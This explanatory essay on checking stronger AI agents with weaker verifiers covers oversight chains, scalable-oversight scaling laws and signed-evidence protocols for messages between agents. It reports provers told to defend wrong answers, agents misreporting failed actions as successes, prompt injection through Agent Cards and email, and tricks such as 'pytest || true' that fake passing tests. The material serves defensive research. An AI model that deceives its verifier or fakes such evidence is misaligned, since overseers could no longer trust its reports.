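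A verifier that is right 98% of the time needs slightly more checks, 610. Its chance of accepting a timetable without clashes is then at least 0.98⁶¹⁰, or about one in 225,000. The true chance could be higher, since some mistakes may do no harm. But if each mistake means reporting a clash that isn't there, the verifier will almost never accept a good timetable. Even with 598 checks, it would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 5,700 checks to accept nine good timetables in ten.

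Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for a conference schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. The reviewer would need to ask 332 random questions. If only a fifth of the questions were random and the rest followed up on whatever looked suspicious, the total would rise to 1,663, because only the random questions have a known chance of exposing a conflict and so count toward the guarantee. The follow-up questions may well be more useful in practice.

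Checking every pair in the exam timetable once is unreliable if one reported clash is enough for rejection. With 200 checks that are each 98% reliable, a good timetable is guaranteed only a 1.8% chance of being accepted. A better rule is to repeat any check that fails and reject the timetable only if the same pair fails twice. If mistakes are independent, the verifier then misses a real clash at most 4% of the time and accepts a good timetable at least 92% of the time, with about four extra checks. However, an agent that reads 12:30 as half past midnight will probably do so both times, so the second check should use a different method. Better still, the agent can compare the times using a few lines of ordinary code, which will almost never misread them.

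### Five checks of a matrix product

Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the answer. Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test in 1977 for matrix products. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two of them means combining every row of the first with every column of the second. Suppose the strong agent claims that

| *A* | *B* | *C*, the claimed product |
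|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 |

The last number should be 50. To test the claim, the verifier picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, computes *B* times *t*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If *t* is (0, 1), then *B* times *t* is (6, 8), and multiplying by *A* gives (22, 50). But *C* times *t* is (22, 51), so the verifier rejects the claim. It would also have caught the error with (1, 1), but not with (0, 0) or (1, 0).

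At least half of all lists expose any wrong product, whatever its size. If one column of *C* contains an error, then for any choice of the other entries in *t*, at most one of the two possible values of that column's entry can hide it. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five independent checks. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while five checks take about 15 million simple operations.

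A verifier that is right 98% of the time can manage five checks. The table shows the guarantees for this verifier under each procedure:

| Procedure | Checks | Accepts a wrong answer, at most | Accepts a right answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of exams | 610 | 5% | 0.0004% |
| Every pair once | 200 | 2% | 1.8% |
| Every pair once, repeating failures | about 204 | 4% | 92% |
| Freivalds' test | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |

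Dividing a review into small checks does not always improve it. Zhang and colleagues compare five of Freivalds' checks with direct multiplication of two matrices with 20 rows and columns, giving the reviewer the same total effort for each. They assume that the reviewer multiplies correctly 93.8% of the time, so direct multiplication could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. The five checks reduce this to 3.3% and accept a right product at least 91.1% of the time. But if direct multiplication is half as demanding as they first assumed, its error on wrong products is almost the same, at 3.4%, and it accepts right ones at least 96.6% of the time. Nobody has yet measured these reliabilities with real reviewers.

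### How reliably language models check arguments

A success rate of 98% per check is optimistic for difficult arguments. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from strong models' solutions to recent competition problems. The best of 29 verifiers, GPT-5, scored 86.5% when correct and incorrect steps were weighted equally. If a verifier were right that often on each step, a correct five-step argument would pass less than half the time. Weaker verifiers instead marked nearly every step as correct.

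Newer models still accept many flawed proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 proofs in university mathematics. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons, and its rejection rate fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts'. The researchers chose proofs that were hard for an automatic checker to judge, so these models would probably do better on ordinary ones.

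Checking an argument step by step helps find errors. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model that judged whole proofs caught eight of ten invalid ones, while a step-by-step procedure rejected all ten. But Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that telling models to grade strictly, step by step, made them reject many correct proofs. They suggest that a model may object to an apparent gap that the proof resolves later.

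Naik and colleagues also found that better instructions and repeated checks can make weak verifiers more accurate. Small models commonly failed in two ways. They repeated a flawed step and declared it valid, or they invented the missing justification. One successful remedy was to have the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. The best procedure ran 12 checks with eight different sets of instructions and accepted a proof if at least eight checks approved it. On one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, again with valid and invalid proofs counting equally. That put it level with much larger models, so a single general question had evidently not brought out all of its ability.

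### Prover-verifier deliberation

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster tested a less formal kind of questioning in *Trust but Verify*, published four months before their theory of imperfect verifiers. Their protocol, prover-verifier deliberation, uses two language models without any special training:

1. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate sub-claims.
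2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim it finds weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the sub-claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. The review ends in rejection if the verifier has not reached a verdict after 12 turns.

The system reports an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The protocol is meant to identify which answers to trust, and does little to improve them.

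The researchers used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They also used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many fields.

| Prover and verifier | Answers reported as reliable | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPQA Diamond* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
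| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The first two pairs show that a smaller model can pick out a stronger model's more reliable answers. The Gemini figures reflect the prover's own accuracy more, since most of the answers its verifier did not accept were also correct. Results also varied between runs. In another run with Sonnet and Haiku, 54.5% of answers qualified as reliable and 93.5% of those were correct.

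A simpler method did about as well on GPQA Diamond. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only unanimous answers. This kept answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct, but it took eight calls to the model per question instead of about three. The two methods caught different errors, and answers that passed both were correct 96.3% of the time. Unanimity doesn't protect against a dishonest prover, though, because the prover can give the same false answer eight times.

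A verifier can find some errors without knowing the subject. If a chemistry derivation has a wrong sign or a step that doesn't follow, asking how one line leads to the next may expose it. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of the chemistry answers, but all of those were correct. A false factual claim stated confidently is much harder to catch, because the verifier must already know something about the fact.

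On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku lacked the knowledge to check Sonnet's answers. Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers but only 25.0% of the right ones. The 7.1-point difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −13.9 to +0.1), but Haiku's approval was clearly no sign that an answer was correct. Haiku may have challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when checking GPT-5.5, accepting 73.5% of right first answers, but it also accepted 36.9% of wrong ones.

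*Trust but Verify* seems mistaken in describing this collapse as a warning that users can see without knowing the right answers. Someone has to know which answers were correct to find out that the accepted ones were no better than the rest, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their later work. Otherwise, Haiku's acceptances on the harder exam would look just like those on the easier one.

### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

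Those experiments used provers that defended the answer they thought best. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and told it to argue for a wrong one, without telling Haiku. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When Sonnet also knew that its verifier was a smaller model and was told to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

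Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same benchmark, 7 of 47, or 14.9%. The numbers are small, but the difference may be because Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions it found hard, whereas the deception tests covered every question, including many where the wrong options are easy to refute. A deceptive agent that can choose when to lie would lie about the hard questions. It could also have trained against Haiku, which Sonnet had not. The 9.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined deceiver would succeed, and it is not an upper limit.

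### How large a gap a weak verifier can bridge

In Freivalds' test, the verifier needs only simple arithmetic, and a prover a million times more powerful gains no advantage. Haiku could not reliably judge Sonnet's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, although the two models belong to the same family. Whether a verifier can check a much stronger prover therefore depends less on the prover's strength than on whether the task splits into checks the verifier can perform reliably. Each check must also have a reasonable chance of exposing an error, or the verifier will need so many checks that its own mistakes determine the result.

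Splitting an answer into sub-claims helps a weaker verifier only if it can judge each one. Suppose the strong agent recommends a new alloy for a bridge and supports its choice with five sub-claims about how metals crack. A verifier that knows no metallurgy cannot judge any of them, however short they are. If they referred to entries in a trusted table of test results, it could check them by looking up and comparing numbers. Giving a verifier good records and tools can let it check more claims and can cost less than using a larger model, but the verifier then depends on the records being right.

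When a check relies on the verifier's own judgement, a stronger prover makes the task harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models often contradict themselves when they are wrong, which a verifier can notice. Strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions read like correct ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter much weaker than the model it guards can catch everything harmful.

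That limit applies to filters that must handle whatever the model receives or produces. The scheduling agent, by contrast, can refuse any answer that comes without checks it can perform. When an answer rests on expertise it lacks, the agent can first test its judgement on equally difficult questions with known answers, if there are any. If it approves wrong answers about as often as right ones, it can pass the whole category to a person or a stronger verifier.

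## Chains in which each system checks the next

If the scheduling agent passes a hard case to a stronger verifier, someone has to check that verifier. One proposal is a chain in which people check the first system, that system checks a slightly stronger one, and so on, so that no checker has to judge a system far beyond its own ability.

Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008) proposed such a chain for guiding an AI far more intelligent than people. The AI would work out the likely consequences of a moral system, and people would judge whether they could accept them. At each step, the AI and a chain of gradually less intelligent AIs, leading back to people, would check whether the most intelligent AI could be trusted. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong says this kind of incremental approach reduces the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trust. He considered the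 procedure imperfect. He also considered it political because the outcome depends on decisions people make along the way.

*AGI Chaining*, a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair on Armstrong's idea, lists his rules for handling failures. If any system in the chain is called untrustworthy, by itself or by another party, people should collect diagnostic information and start again from the beginning. They should also start again if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. The rules don't cover a break that nobody notices, in which case the entry concludes that "we're probably doomed". The method is also slow, because each system must remain simple enough for its predecessor to understand.

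In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson cites Armstrong and turns the chain into an induction over generations. People would build a first AGI that they can prove safe and motivate it to find ways to build a second and prove that one safe too. The second would do the same for the third. She calls this argument only a "weak proof" and expects that people may be unable to understand the proof methods of later generations, in which case they could not audit those later links themselves.

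### What the induction assumes

Suppose people establish that system 1 has some property, and that any system with the property approves only successors that also have it. Then every approved system has the property, no matter how long the chain is. The second assumption is the harder one to establish, because several things must hold at every link.

The property being checked must stay the same along the whole chain. Suppose people require that no student has two exams at once, and the second system restates this as "no student has two exams with the same starting time". The restated rule would allow a student to have a three-hour exam at 9:00 and another at 11:00. Every later system could check that rule without error and still miss the clash.

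Each checker must also stay trustworthy after passing its own check. It may gain new tools or memories, or rewrite part of its code, before it examines its successor. The check therefore has to cover the system's future conduct, including whether it will check honestly, which is much harder to establish than the correctness of a finished program. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that oversight can fail when the evidence reviewers use isn't independent, and that failures may then persist across successors. For example, a flawed system might write its successor's tests and leave out those it would fail itself.

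Finally, each step must be small enough for the checker to judge. A small increase in general ability does not guarantee this, because a successor that is only slightly better overall may have learned a subject, such as metallurgy, that its checker knows nothing about. Developers can make the steps smaller, but the chain then needs more links.

### How errors compound

Suppose a chain has 50 links, and each has a 99% chance of holding if all the earlier ones have held. The chance that the whole chain holds is

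0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. For a 99% chance overall, each link could fail only about once in 5,000 times. Later links can't be relied on to correct an earlier failure, because an untrustworthy system may approve an untrustworthy successor.

A chain may also need many more checks than it has links. If developers propose 20 candidates at each of 50 steps, there are 1,000 chances to accept a bad one. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that the total risk of accepting a bad candidate is at most the sum of the risks at each check, provided that each risk estimate holds regardless of the earlier results. Limiting the risk at each check to one in 100,000 therefore keeps the total to at most 1%. If a single test accepts a bad candidate no more than a third of the time, taking the majority result of 209 independent runs meets that limit.

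Reusing a test can break the condition on earlier events. In a version of Lu's example, developers hide one task out of 20 and test 20 candidates, each of which can do a different task. The first candidate has a 5% chance of passing. But if the developers use the same hidden task for all the candidates, one is certain to pass, although it is no better than the rest.

If each proof check has an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total risk over 1,000 checks is only about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The weak points are then the premises outside the mathematics, such as whether the property being proved is the right one and whether the checker follows the protocol honestly. But people hardly need a chain for claims that such proofs can handle, because soundness doesn't depend on the prover's power. They could use the same verifier to question the fiftieth system directly. Chains are mainly useful for claims that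 require judgement, and nobody knows how to reduce the error of a judgement to anything like 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Measuring oversight across a skill gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often chains of oversight would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and the overseen system has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

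1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Researchers gave each language model one rating as an overseer and another as an overseen system, based on games between all pairs of models. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against a system with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

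| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

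These estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game, so splitting the gap further would not improve them. Debate appears to do best, but a judge in that game would be right half the time by tossing a coin. Success generally fell as the gap grew. Engels and colleagues also point out that risks accumulate if people repeat the process. If each new chain has a 10% chance of failing irreversibly, at least one of the first seven is more likely than not to fail.

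Their formula shows why there is a best number of steps. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. If *n* equal steps cover a total gap of 1,000 points, the overseen system leads by 1,000/*n* − 400 points at each step:

| Steps | Overseen system's lead | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
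|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 36.0% | 13.0% |
| 5 | −200 | 76.0% | 25.3% |
| 10 | −300 | 84.9% | 19.5% |
| 20 | −350 | 88.2% | 8.2% |

Five steps are best here. Adding more makes each step more reliable, but not by enough to make up for the extra steps. Even a very small step can't succeed more than 91% of the time, because that is how often this overseer beats a system of its own ability. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage over a system of equal ability. For a 1,000-point gap, that step would succeed only 0.3% of the time.

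In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the size of the gap, because overseers benefited more from general ability than the systems they oversaw. In Backdoor Code, where overseers benefited less, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger ones.

Engels and colleagues played only single-step games and multiplied the results to estimate whole chains. They acknowledge that errors at different links may depend on each other, which could make real chains better or worse than the estimates. They also instructed models to act as opponents rather than training them to, which may have made the models easier to oversee. More fundamentally, the calculation treats a system that loses one game as a trustworthy overseer in the next. Finding the flaw in a system's program doesn't make the system honest, so the estimates assume that checkers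 are trustworthy without testing it.

There is little practical experience to fill this gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Scalable oversight is the general name for supervising systems that may surpass their supervisors.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

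Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker model as a teacher instead of a checker. The teacher labels examples, and a stronger student trains on the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that students could surpass their teachers this way. On chess puzzles, the benefit levelled off as the gap between teacher and student grew, but accuracy kept rising when they first trained two models of intermediate size, each on labels from the one before. They still concluded that this simple kind of chain would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

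A student can surpass its teacher if it already has relevant knowledge that the teacher's labels help bring out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical model, where the student knows from earlier training which features could matter for each task.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, improved the chain by discarding labels that were probably wrong. They trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether an answer was correct, and kept only the answers with the highest estimates. On chess puzzles, their weakest teacher, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, was right 6.9% of the time. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, achieved the following scores after different kinds of training:

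| Training labels | Puzzles solved by the largest student |
|---|---|
| Weakest teacher, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Chain of teachers, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| Correct answers | 40.0% |
| Weakest teacher, filtered | 44.1% |
| Chain of teachers, filtered | 48.2% |

The filtered labels did better than the correct answers mainly because the filter selected puzzles more useful for training. When the researchers replaced the weakest teacher's moves on the selected puzzles with the official answers, the student still solved 43.6%.

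The result did not carry over to every model family. With OLMo 2 models, the largest student solved 41.5% after training on filtered labels from the weakest teacher, compared with 54.5% after training on correct answers. The filter also has to learn from examples with known answers, and it became less reliable when the kind of task changed. For a task where nobody knows the answers, developers would have to hope that a filter trained on easier examples still works. Even a large gain in chess skill is no evidence that the student would check the next system honestly.

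### What a fixed means of verification can accept

As systems in a chain improve, they may find answers that earlier ones missed, but they cannot necessarily get new kinds of claims accepted. Lu separates the two by describing a means of verification with one rule for the records a system may submit and another for the records the checker accepts. A record might be an answer with its supporting evidence. The frontier is the set of tasks for which the checker would accept some permitted record.

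Suppose a successor normally submits only records that the old rules permitted, and the new checker accepts a task on the basis of a record only if the old checker would have. Lu proves that every task the successor can then get accepted lies inside the old frontier, because any record that passes now was already permitted and would have passed before.

For example, suppose the scheduling agent accepts a report that no timetable exists only if the report lists 11 exams, every two of which share a student. A stronger successor may find such groups that its predecessor missed. But some exam lists have no such group and still can't be scheduled. No successor can get a true report about these lists accepted, even if it has a proof that it finds convincing. The university would have to change the rules, for instance by accepting sum-check proofs.

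Lu demonstrated the difference on small logic programs. Each program combines yes-or-no inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one output remains. Each operation is AND, OR or XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. All operations start as AND, and under the old rules a repair agent may change only those in the bottom row. With eight inputs, the old rules allow 81 different targets, compared with 2,187 if the agent may change every operation.

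With full permissions, an agent that tried programs one by one needed 1,094 calls to the verifier on average. An agent that also used the verifier's counterexamples to rule out programs needed about 10. Both could reach all 2,187 targets, so the counterexamples greatly reduced the number of calls without extending what the search could find. The agents were ordinary search procedures, and no language model took part.

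A case with four inputs shows why better search cannot replace a change of rules. The target is "first and second, or third and fourth", so the correct output is true when the first two inputs are true and the others are false. Under the old rules the last operation is always AND, so both pairs would have to give true. But AND, OR and XOR all give false for two false inputs, so no permitted program can produce the target.

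Lu proves that repeating a check in independent runs on the same record and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer but doesn't change the set of acceptable tasks.

Lu describes the containment theorem as elementary. It doesn't limit what a system can do without verification. Under the theorem, if people keep the rules fixed along a chain, they know what kinds of claims every later system can get accepted, but that range never grows beyond the original frontier. If a later generation changes the rules instead, someone must establish that the new checks are still sound, and people may no longer be able to do that themselves.

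Better verification also cannot supply a missing goal. Suppose the university wants its exams either all within one week or spread over at least three, and the agents have no way to infer which. No timetable satisfies both goals, so Lu's argument implies that a checker guaranteed never to accept a wrong timetable, whichever goal the university has, must reject every timetable. The agents have to ask the university which it wants.

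## Evidence attached to messages between deployed agents

Only the university can tell the agents which timetable it prefers. But if a test ran or the registrar approved a request, another party may have witnessed it. An attestation is a signed record of an event, made by a party other than the agent that reports it. A weak agent can check an attestation even if it couldn't do the recorded work itself. The standard protocols for exchanging messages between agents do not provide attestations, but developers can add them.

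### What the current protocols standardise

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over work. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it, and companies already use it in supply chains and financial services. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes an exchange roughly as follows:

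1. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, the address to which other agents should send work, and how they must log in.
2. Another agent, the client, reads the card, logs in and sends a message.
3. The remote agent replies at once or opens a task, which the client can follow through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed".
4. The remote agent returns the result, such as a document or a set of data.

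The client sees only what the remote agent chooses to return, not its reasoning, memory or tools. The state "completed" therefore means only that the remote agent has reported the task complete. In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was close to release.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and databases. Its maintainers describe the July 2026 revision as the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers no longer have to store session data, because each request carries everything needed to handle it, including the client software's name and version. The revision also requires clients to check which login server sent a response, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass off one server as another. But the client supplies its own name and version, and an agent can still misreport a tool's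 output to other agents.

### What a signed card establishes

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on Agent Cards. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that clients send their work to the wrong agent. An attacker can also hide instructions in a card's descriptions, which the client's language model then reads.

Signatures help with the first attack. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, in which the same content always gives the same bytes, and signs the result. The client converts its copy the same way and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails.

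An attacker can still sign a card with their own key. Ghumare therefore separates the integrity of a card from whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The signature also doesn't guarantee that the list of skills is accurate, because the publisher wrote the list. A dishonest publisher can even sign a card that contains hidden instructions.

The signature also covers only the card. A2A messages themselves are unsigned (Ghosh 2026, *PCM*). Developers can sign them using a separate standard for web requests, but the signatures show only which key signed a message, not whether its content is true.

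### A refund request with evidence

Ghosh's proposed protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), attaches attestations to individual claims. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Agent A claims that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular website. Any of these claims may be false. Agent A may have followed malicious instructions in an email or web page (prompt injection), or its language model may have reported a failed action as a success.

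PCM relies on a separate service, the attesting signer, that A cannot control. The signer holds all the signing keys. The protocol works as follows:

1. Before A uses a tool, it asks the signer, which allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. The signer records the decision in a log that A cannot write to.
2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs the tool itself, the signer records the result as A's own report.
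3. A writes its message and attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer then signs the whole message.
4. B checks the signatures and records, without having to contact A or the signer.

B also has to confirm that the records come from the log. The signer arranges the log as a Merkle tree and signs the tree's fingerprint. In the refund example, the log has nine records, numbered 0 to 8. To show that record 3 is in the log, A sends it with four fingerprints. B computes the fingerprint of record 3 and combines it with that of record 2. It combines the result with the fingerprint for records 0 and 1, then with the one for records 4 to 7, and then with that of record 8. If the final result matches the signed fingerprint, record 3 is in the log. With a million records, B would need only 20 fingerprints.

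B then gives each claim one of three results:

- Proven: a record from a party other than A shows what the claim states.
- Unproven: A sent no evidence, or the evidence is only A's own report, or it shows less than A claimed, such as an attempt to connect to a website.
- Failed: the claim is malformed, the evidence does not pass the checks, or no record supports the claim.

B rejects a message if any claim fails. If none fails but some remain unproven, B can accept the message but should treat those claims as A's word. Ghosh gives these variations of the refund request:

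| Message from A | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund of $120, with records of Alice's approval | Accepted |
| The same, plus a claim without evidence that the tests passed | Accepted as unproven |
| Refund of $120, with one record's fingerprint altered | Rejected |
| Refund of $500, with records of Alice's approval | Rejected, because the limit is $200 |

### Matching records to claims

A genuine record can still support a false claim. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so A could ask to read a harmless file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and get Alice to approve it. An early draft of PCM would have accepted this as proof that Alice had approved "refund-81-approved". B now needs three linked records showing what A proposed to do, the signer's request for approval, and Alice's answer. B can also check that the approval covers the refund in the message, since Alice may have approved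 $5 when A is asking for $50.

Test results have a similar problem. The command "pytest || true" runs a test suite but reports success even if the tests fail, so the executor could truthfully record that the command succeeded. PCM therefore accepts only plain test commands from a fixed list and treats a claim about any other command as failed, whatever evidence comes with it.

### Authority that can only narrow

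PCM uses grants to define how far A's authority extends, because evidence that Alice approved something does not establish this. In the example, Alice's grant allows A to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. The signer issues a first grant only after a named person has approved its exact terms, and that person cannot be the one whose agent is asking.

Alice's grant does not allow A to pass its authority on. Suppose it did. A could then ask the signer to let another agent request up to $150 on order 81 for half an hour. The signer would refuse a limit of $250, a grant that left out the order number, or one that lasted beyond Alice's hour. If *S*₀ is the set of requests that Alice's grant allows and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the sets that later grants allow, then

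… ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀.

The chain allows nothing outside the terms Alice approved, however long it is. B rechecks every link, so it would notice if a faulty signer had issued a grant that was too broad. In the tests, Ghosh used the signer's key to sign 11 grants that the signer should have refused, and B rejected all of them.

Nobody can cancel a grant early in the current version, so the signer limits first grants to 24 hours. If Alice changes her mind after ten minutes, A can still request the refund until the hour is up.

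### Tests on false messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them false, based on real test suites, web requests, file changes and approvals. Some of the false messages described invented events. Others altered genuine records, borrowed evidence from another agent's work, repeated an old message or widened a grant of permission. Messages were labelled true or false based on what had happened, not on a verifier's opinion.

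Of 712 false messages, PCM rejected 626, accepted 76 as unproven, and fully accepted 10, or 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). Those 10 all cited genuine evidence that was out of date. In five, a test suite had passed, but the code then changed and the suite failed. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice and cited the first version.

The comparison included models of other protocols, including SCITT and AP2. SCITT is a standard for showing that a record is in a trusted log. AP2 uses signed mandates that state who authorised a purchase and within what limits.

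| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, of 712 | Honest messages accepted, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | 83 |
| A2A with a signed card | 712 | 83 |
| Signed web requests, with a check for repeats | 682 | 83 |
| SCITT log receipts | 550 | 83 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 | 67 |
| Signed requests, log receipts and mandates together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69, plus 12 as unproven |

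Even three methods combined let through more than half of the false messages. Log receipts show that a record exists, but SCITT has no rule for deciding whether the record supports the claim. Mandates cover authority to buy something and provide no evidence that a test passed.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks. The plain A2A receiver in this test checks nothing, so it was bound to accept all 712. Ghosh modeled the other protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. Ghosh also designed PCM, the false messages and both programs that checked them.

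The 1.4% came from a second run of the benchmark. In the first, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages. One weakness involved the internet address 0127.0.0.1, which some software reads as 127.0.0.1 and other software as 87.0.0.1, so an agent could "prove" that it had reached an address it had never contacted. Ghosh fixed this and two other faults, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again. The second run shows that the fixes work, but it is weaker evidence about attacks nobody had thought of. A better test would let other people attack the protocol with full knowledge of its rules. An attacker who knew about outdated evidence could use it every time, so a determined liar could succeed more often than 1.4% of the time.

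PCM also rejected two honest messages in which the agent claimed to have reached a website. The agent had reached it, but the site returned "page not found", so the executor recorded a failed request.

The checks are fast, with the two verifiers taking a median of 0.8 and 1.2 milliseconds per message. A message with one proven claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes long. The sender may have to wait about a second for the signer to issue a fingerprint that covers the latest records.

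### Outdated evidence

A receiver can reduce the risk of outdated evidence by rejecting records older than, say, one minute, but a newer record can still be outdated if the code changed thirty seconds ago. For a later version, Ghosh proposes that the executor record a fingerprint of the exact code it tested. The scheduling agent could then compare this with the fingerprint of the program it received and notice any difference. Another proposal is for the sender to include every record from the cited event up to the moment it sends the message. This would reveal any later failure of the same tests, but would add about one kilobyte per record.

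### Why the gap matters less for records

The scheduling agent can check a test record from a far stronger agent as easily as one from a simple script. It computes fingerprints, checks signatures and compares entries, all without having to follow the other agent's reasoning. One of the verifiers is an ordinary program of about 1,200 lines, so a sender cannot persuade it.

The gap in ability still matters because PCM, like the cryptographic arguments in which a prover commits to a text, assumes that the sender cannot break the cryptography. A stronger agent may also be better at finding a flaw in the signer's software or taking control of the executor. Whoever obtains the signing key can forge messages, grants and log records. Independent witnesses can countersign the log's fingerprints, which makes it hard to rewrite the log unnoticed, but in the current version they do not countersign messages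 or grants.

The university therefore has to trust the signer instead of the strong agent. This is a substantial improvement if the signer is a small, well-protected service and the agent constantly reads untrusted text. It is a smaller improvement if the strong agent's company also runs the signer, because the university would be protected against an agent that misreports its work but not against a company that wanted to deceive it. Protecting against the company as well would require a signer and an executor run by someone both sides trust.

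Logs omit much of what the scheduling agent needs to know. PCM has claim types for passed tests, approvals, contacted websites and written files, but none for whether a timetable is fair to students who work at night. PCM also does not examine intentions, so a compromised agent can still request any refund within its grant, even one that no customer asked for. If A wrote the test suite's settings file, even a proven test result may leave out the tests that would have failed.

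The sender also chooses which records to attach. The strong agent can use PCM to prove that it wrote the timetable file, but not that it never copied the enrolment lists elsewhere. A message may also convey more than its visible claims to the agent that reads it.

### Identity credentials

PCM identifies agents by names that a particular signer has assigned, but an agent that moves between companies needs an identity that other organisations can check. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that does not depend on a single provider. The agent's controller creates a pair of keys and registers an identifier for the agent on a blockchain. An issuer, such as a testing organisation, checks claims about the agent and signs them as credentials. To verify a credential, another agent sends a fresh random number, which the first agent signs together with the credential. An impostor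 who has copied the credential but lacks the secret key cannot produce this signature.

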